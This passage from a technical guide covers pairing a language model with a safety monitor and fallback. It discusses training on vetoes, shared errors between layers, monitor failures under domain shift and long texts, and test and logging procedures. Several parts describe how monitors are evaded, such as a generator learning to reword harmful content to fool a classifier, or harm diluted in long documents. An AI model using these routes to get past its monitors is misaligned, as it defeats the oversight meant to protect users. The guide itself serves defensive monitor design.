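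People therefore need to review vetoes before anyone trains on them. A random sample of 500 vetoes would contain about ten harmful drafts and 490 harmless ones. The harmful drafts can serve as negative examples for training the generator, and the harmless ones show where the monitor needs correcting.

Even if every veto is reviewed perfectly, the vetoes don't include the harmful drafts that the monitor missed. Suppose the generator writes 100 harmful drafts in a test, the monitor catches 95 of them, and the developer then trains the generator on those 95 vetoes. The table compares two possible results.

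| | Before training | After: mostly the caught kinds disappear | After: some harm also returns in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts | 100 | 15 | 30 |
| Vetoed | 95 | 10 | 10 |
| Missed | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 67% | 33% |

In the first case, the training has worked. The generator writes far fewer harmful drafts, and no more of them reach users than before. The monitor's detection rate still falls, because the remaining drafts are the ones it is worst at catching. In the second case, four times as many harmful replies reach users. In both cases, the vetoes in the operator's log fall from 95 to 10.

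Training against a monitor can teach a model to satisfy the monitor without becoming safer. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty could fail altogether if a program finds an unintended way to earn reward. There was no sign of this in the docking experiment, where programs that learned to avoid interventions also obeyed the speed limits when the monitor was off. But that monitor measured speed directly, so the only way to satisfy it was to slow down. A language model can lower a classifier's score by rewording the same content.

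### Relying on the monitor for caution

A developer can also create dependence deliberately, by making the generator less cautious because a monitor will check its output. Suppose the generator alone answers 10% of harmful requests, and the monitor misses 5% of harmful answers. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests get an answer. The developer then relaxes the generator so that it refuses fewer harmless questions, and it now answers 40% of harmful requests. With the monitor working, the share that get an answer rises to 2%. If the monitor breaks down and the system lets everything through, the share is 40% instead of 10%.

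When the caution is in a separate classifier, developers can correct any excess by retraining the classifier, as Anthropic did for biology. If the caution had been in Fable itself, Anthropic would have had to change the model and then check all of the model's other behavior.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against going too far in this direction. They say runtime assurance can add confidence but can't replace having some confidence in the primary controller. This matters most when the same model also runs without some of its safeguards, as Fable 5 does under the name Mythos 5, because any caution that existed only in those safeguards would then be missing.

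### Whether to keep the monitor independent

The main reason to keep the monitor out of training is that the developer can then use its vetoes to measure how safe the generator is. A drop in vetoes is good evidence of a safer generator only if nobody has trained the generator to reduce them. Keeping the two separate also makes them less likely to fail on the same requests, and lets the developer replace either one without having to work out what the other learned from it.

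But vetoes show how the generator fails with real users, and such examples are hard to invent in advance. If training ignores them, the generator keeps making the same mistakes, and the monitor could miss any one of them. Oh and colleagues note that in earlier control studies, a policy trained without knowledge of its filter could keep attempting unsafe actions and cause chattering. A chat system with such a generator would keep handing conversations over, losing context each time.

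For free text, the developer can get most of this benefit without using the monitor's score as a reward. Reviewers decide which vetoed drafts were harmful and write better replies, and the developer trains the generator on those. The developer should add harmful drafts from other sources, such as user reports, so that the generator also learns to avoid harms the monitor misses. If the training process needs an automatic score, it should come from a different classifier built from different data, and the deployed monitor should stay out of the process.

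This separation matters less when a gate measures the failure itself. The shopping agent can safely train with the $2,000 limit in place, because it can't change the bank balance through wording. The developer should record each blocked payment as the agent's own proposal and penalize it. Otherwise, the agent could learn that trying to overspend carries no penalty, and then overspend when a customer's bank has no such gate.

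## Test the pair together, and again when either changes

By this stage, a designer usually has benchmark results for the generator, and a detection rate and a false-positive rate for the monitor. These scores alone don't predict how the two perform together, because that also depends on which cases each one gets wrong and what happens after a veto.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem with a simulated car. A neural network looked for pedestrians, and a monitor stopped the car if the camera image lost contrast or the network's detections were inconsistent from one image to the next. The monitor did well as a classifier, catching about three-quarters of the network's errors and raising false alarms on only 6.5% of images.

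The researchers then simulated 53 complete drives. Without the monitor, 15% ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented half of those. It also cut the time the car spent moving by 80%, because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive. Each drive had 220 images, so at least one false alarm was very likely.

### Four measures for the whole system

Guerin and colleagues compare three systems on the same test cases: the model alone, the model with its monitor, and an ideal model that makes no errors. If *S* is the average safety score and *U* is the average amount of useful work, their measures are

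harm prevented = *S*(with monitor) − *S*(model alone)

harm remaining = *S*(ideal model) − *S*(with monitor)

useful work lost = *U*(model alone) − *U*(with monitor)

They call these safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. The first two add up to the harm that the model would do alone.

A veto can make things worse, so harm prevented can be negative. In another of their tests, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. It removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored each site separately, but only about a third when they scored the site where the drone landed. Sometimes the monitor had rejected a good site and left only worse ones.

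A language model with a fallback needs a fourth measure, *handover failures*, which are errors caused by the switch itself, such as a flight booked twice or an instruction that the fallback never received. Suppose a designer runs 1,000 test tasks, 100 of them harmful requests.

| | Generator alone | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that end in harm | 40 | 7 |
| Harmless requests that end in harm | 0 | 2 |
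| Harmless tasks completed | 810 | 785 |

The monitor vetoes 36 of the generator's 40 harmful drafts, a detection rate of 90%. But the fallback gives a harmful answer to three of those 36 requests, and false vetoes leave two people without urgent advice. Together with the four drafts the monitor missed, that leaves nine harmful outcomes, so the system reduces harmful outcomes by 31, or 78%. It also loses 25 useful tasks. If ten of those are handover failures, improving the handover could recover them without changing the monitor.

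### When two layers miss the same thing

Suppose the generator wrongly answers 5% of harmful requests and the monitor misses 5%. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, each fails on 500. If the failures are independent, both fail on 25 requests, or 0.25%. If half of the monitor's misses are also the generator's, both fail on 250, or 2.5%. The separate scores are the same in both cases, but in the second the monitor catches only half of the harmful requests that the generator answers, which are the ones it is needed for.

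Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for the joint miss rate *J*:

*J* = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *p* and *q* are the separate miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. In the example, a correlation of about 0.47 is enough to multiply the joint miss rate by ten. The joint rate cannot exceed the lower of the two rates, here 5%.

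In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this overlap on 1,119 agent actions, such as shell commands, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Missed separately | Predicted joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
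| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Two judges together amounted to only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers under Yang's stricter count, and using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage. The rules and one judge amounted to about two. However, no attacker was trying to get around the rules in this test, and the rules missed 52.9% of actions outside the fields they covered, mostly in cloud computing.

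Improving one layer's score may not improve the system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself but caught a few that the judges had missed.

The scores also depend on how the evaluator counts cases that a layer refers to a human. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is right only for an operator who has someone available to review the referrals.

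Other studies find that language models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

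Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a monitor from a different model family than the generator barely helped. They had pairs of models judge the same factual claims, using probes on the models' hidden states. With one type of probe, pairing different families lowered the correlation between the models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the difference between the models. These models judged fixed claims, and the overlap could be larger when one model checks another's writing.

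*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI safety in general, where extra layers help only to the extent that they fail in different situations. False alarms need a joint test too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) estimated from separate tests that seven safeguards combined would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but measured 83% when the safeguards ran together.

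An operator can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. An operator could do the same with "this payment is within the limit" and "this payment exceeds the limit". The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

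### Unfamiliar inputs are not the same as errors

One way to prepare for change is to add a detector that sends unfamiliar inputs to the fallback. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on image classifiers given a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, assuming a detector that could always tell the two apart. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new kinds of objects, the detector still typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar pictures. The detector did worse when the unfamiliar pictures were altered versions of familiar ones.

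A novelty detector also rejects inputs that the model handles well. In one example, the classifier was still right about 80% of the time on artificially brightened pictures. With a language model, the detector would flag a question about a newly approved drug even if the model answered it correctly, and would miss a question about aspirin even if the model gave the wrong dose.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for a system that finds runways in camera images. Three kinds of monitor together rejected about half of the sources of error but reduced availability by about 0.3. The novelty detector looked efficient on clean images but lost this advantage on corrupted ones because it fired too often.

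For a monitored language model, asking what has changed is more useful. The table lists the likely first failure for each of four kinds of distribution shift.

| What changes | What is likely to fail first | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests, files or languages | The monitor | Vetoes cluster in one subject, or become rarer as texts get longer |
| The generator | A monitor that reads its hidden states | Scores change on requests that are the same as before |
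| The monitor or the fallback | The threshold, or the fallback's capacity | Vetoes or unanswered requests jump on the day of the release |
| Conversations, because of earlier vetoes | The model that takes over | Errors cluster in the first turns after a switch |

### New inputs: specialised subjects and long texts

*EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on finance, medicine and law. One harmful prompt is a request for ways to hide high "haircuts", the finance term for reductions in an asset's value to allow for risk. A monitor that can't interpret the term may miss the harm. The table gives F1 scores on public tests and on this specialised one.

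| Monitor | Prompts: public | Prompts: specialised | Replies: public | Replies: specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 84.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 68.4 | 17.3 | 58.0 | 9.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 36.7 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 0.6 |

ShieldGemma nearly stopped working, while WildGuard kept almost the same scores. But WildGuard scored 77.4 on specialised replies overall and only 62.8 in medicine. F1 also depends on the mix of examples, so small differences between the public and specialised columns mean little. Choi and colleagues' own monitor scored 93.3 on the specialised prompts, partly because they had trained it on examples made in much the same way. All the specialised examples are in English, so an operator who serves users in other languages has to test each language separately.

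Public test sets can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 published ones. The new prompts were also less explicit, so familiarity with the published ones may explain only part of the gap. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that monitors have higher precision than recall across subjects. Their errors therefore tend to be misses, which users rarely report.

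Text length has an even larger effect. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful texts inside harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 monitor configurations. At 256 words, the monitors caught 76% of the harmful texts on average. At about 32,000 words they caught 25%, while their accuracy on harmless texts hardly changed.

| Monitor | Harmful texts caught at 256 words | At about 4,000 words | At about 32,000 words |
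|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict | 85% | 69% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 15% |

The main cause was dilution. When Chen and colleagues filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Checking long texts in pieces helped, but every piece is another chance for a false positive. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pieces and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 27% of harmless 64-piece documents. It may also miss harm that is spread over several pieces.

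Retrieved documents can also change a monitor's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five monitors and found that adding just one harmless, irrelevant document made their judgements significantly worse. A monitor for an agent that searches the web therefore needs to be tested with search results in the context.

A last problem with new inputs is poor *calibration*, meaning that a monitor's confidence doesn't match how often it is right. A well-calibrated monitor is right about nine times in ten when it is 90% confident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that several monitors, including the Llama Guard models and WildGuard, were overconfident. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were among the best at sorting harmful from harmless text on new test sets, but their confidence was less reliable. Poor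 calibration matters most in a two-stage check that escalates only uncertain cases.

### A new generator

A monitor that reads hidden states depends on the model that produces them, because the same number in a hidden state can mean something different in another model. Khatri and colleagues did not test their probe on any model other than Llama 3.1 8B. The operator should expect to retrain the probe and reset its threshold every time the generator is upgraded.

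A monitor that reads only text depends less on the generator, because instructions for making a poison are dangerous whichever model writes them. But a new generator may write different kinds of harmful text. For example, it may refuse all the obviously harmful requests and answer only the subtle ones, which are also the hardest for the monitor to detect.

Upgrading both models can make the system less safe even if each one improves. Suppose the generator and the monitor each miss 5% of harmful requests, and the correlation between their misses is 0.1. Both miss the same request 0.7% of the time. After an upgrade, each misses only 4%, but the correlation rises to 0.4, as could happen if more accurate models share more errors. Both now miss the same request 1.7% of the time, more than twice the earlier rate.

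### A new monitor or fallback

A new monitor needs a new threshold, because a score of 0.5 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.5 from another. Results can also vary a lot between versions of a model. Among Yang's judges, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, with referrals counted as catches.

How the software presents cases to the monitor can matter as much as the model version. Of 379 harmless actions, one run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 falsely flagged 6 and another falsely flagged 76. The runs differed in the wording of the instructions and the number of actions per batch, among other things. An operator should therefore test the monitor again after editing its instructions, even if the model is the same. The overlap between judges varied less across runs than their separate error rates did, and in every run two judges were worth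 far less than two independent layers.

The operator should test a new fallback on a sample of vetoed requests, giving it the partial answers but not the reasoning behind them, as in a real handover.

### Conversations that vetoes create

The system itself causes the last kind of shift. Before launch, no logs contain a paragraph that Fable started and Opus finished, or a conversation that returns to Fable after ten replies from Opus. Both models and the monitor may therefore have had no such text in their training data.

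Vetoes also change what users write, so a test set of first attempts leaves out the reworded requests that follow a veto. If the monitor vetoes 5,000 harmless requests and users reword and resubmit half of them, it receives 2,500 extra requests. Many of these are close to its threshold, where small changes in wording can reverse its decision.

The damage may also appear late. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that a tutor model can start with suitable explanations and drift over several turns into ones that are too advanced. A switch can speed up this drift if the fallback doesn't know what the student has already understood. To detect this, an operator can track the error rate by the number of turns since the last switch. If the rate is 2% in ordinary turns and 9% in the two turns after a switch, the handover is the likely cause, although harder subjects could also explain part of the difference.

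### A test procedure

The following tests measure the whole system. The operator should run them after any change to the generator, the monitor, the threshold, the fallback or their instructions, and at regular intervals, because users change without notice.

1. **Replay logged traffic.** Run the old and new systems on the same recorded requests and compare the results case by case. If each system vetoes 100 requests but only 60 are the same, the veto rate hides 80 changed decisions, and reviewers should read those first. Add requests known to be harmful, because ordinary traffic contains too few.
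2. **Inject false vetoes.** In a test environment, have the software veto harmless turns at random. Suppose the system completes 90% of tasks without these vetoes and 72% with them. Each false veto then costs 0.18 tasks on average, so 5,000 false vetoes would cost about 900.
3. **Inject misses.** Let known harmful drafts past the monitor in a sandbox, and check whether a payment limit, a tool check or a later review stops them. Record how long that takes.
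4. **Force handovers at awkward moments.** Switch models in the middle of a sentence, after a failed test, and just after a payment has gone through but before the agent has received the receipt. Repeat this with the fallback at its rate limit. Then check that no action happened twice and no instruction disappeared.
5. **Record which model answered.** For every turn, log the model that the software requested, the model that replied, the monitor's version and score, the threshold, and any completed actions.

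The users in the replayed logs were responding to the old generator, so their later messages may make no sense after a new reply. The operator can replay one turn at a time, each with its original history, and use simulated users to test longer conversations. Random vetoes don't reflect that real false vetoes fall mostly on sensitive subjects, so the second test should also include harmless requests that the monitor really did veto.

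Showing that a failure is rare takes many tests. If *n* independent tests show no failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the joint miss rate is below 0.25%, the operator therefore needs about 1,200 harmful requests with no joint miss. With 100 requests and no joint miss, the operator can rule out only rates above about 3%.

### Logs and benchmarks that mix two models

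Ordinary logs can miss the refusals these tests are meant to find. Anthropic returns refusals as successful responses, even in batch jobs, so a count of failed requests doesn't include them.

The model that replies may also differ from the one requested. In Yang's study, the software requested Claude Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was the field that names the serving model. The substitution affected 79% of the dangerous actions in one set and 32% in another, so comparing the two sets would partly have meant comparing two models.

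The same thing can distort a benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, maintains an evaluation tool called Inspect. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that when a classifier blocks a task and no fallback takes over, the task typically scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed. Suppose a cybersecurity test has 200 tasks, the monitor blocks 60, and the generator solves 98 of the other 140.

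| What the evaluator reports | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocked tasks count as failures | 49% |
| A fallback solves half of the blocked tasks | 64% |
| Only tasks the generator attempted | 70% |

None of these is the generator's score on the full test. The 49% is the most misleading when testing for dangerous skills, because the generator could be much more capable once someone gets past the monitor. The 70% may also be wrong, since the blocked tasks could be harder or easier than the rest.

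Inspect can help separate the models by recording which model was requested and which answered for each response, including turns that went straight to the fallback after an earlier veto. It also counts the fallbacks in each task, so an evaluator can list the affected tasks and score them separately. Another setting turns a refusal into an error. By default, the first error stops the whole evaluation, so an evaluator who wants to continue has to change that default too. When a fallback answers, the record omits the category of the original refusal, which makes it harder to tell which classifier caused the switch.

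Even with these records, the separate scores may not predict the pair's score. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench results, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, but the average of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's scores, weighted by how often Fable fell back to Opus, predicts 86.9%. The 2.6-point gap could come from context lost at the handover, from the greater difficulty of the tasks that triggered the classifiers, or from chance. Forcing handovers on random tasks would show how much of the gap comes from the handover.
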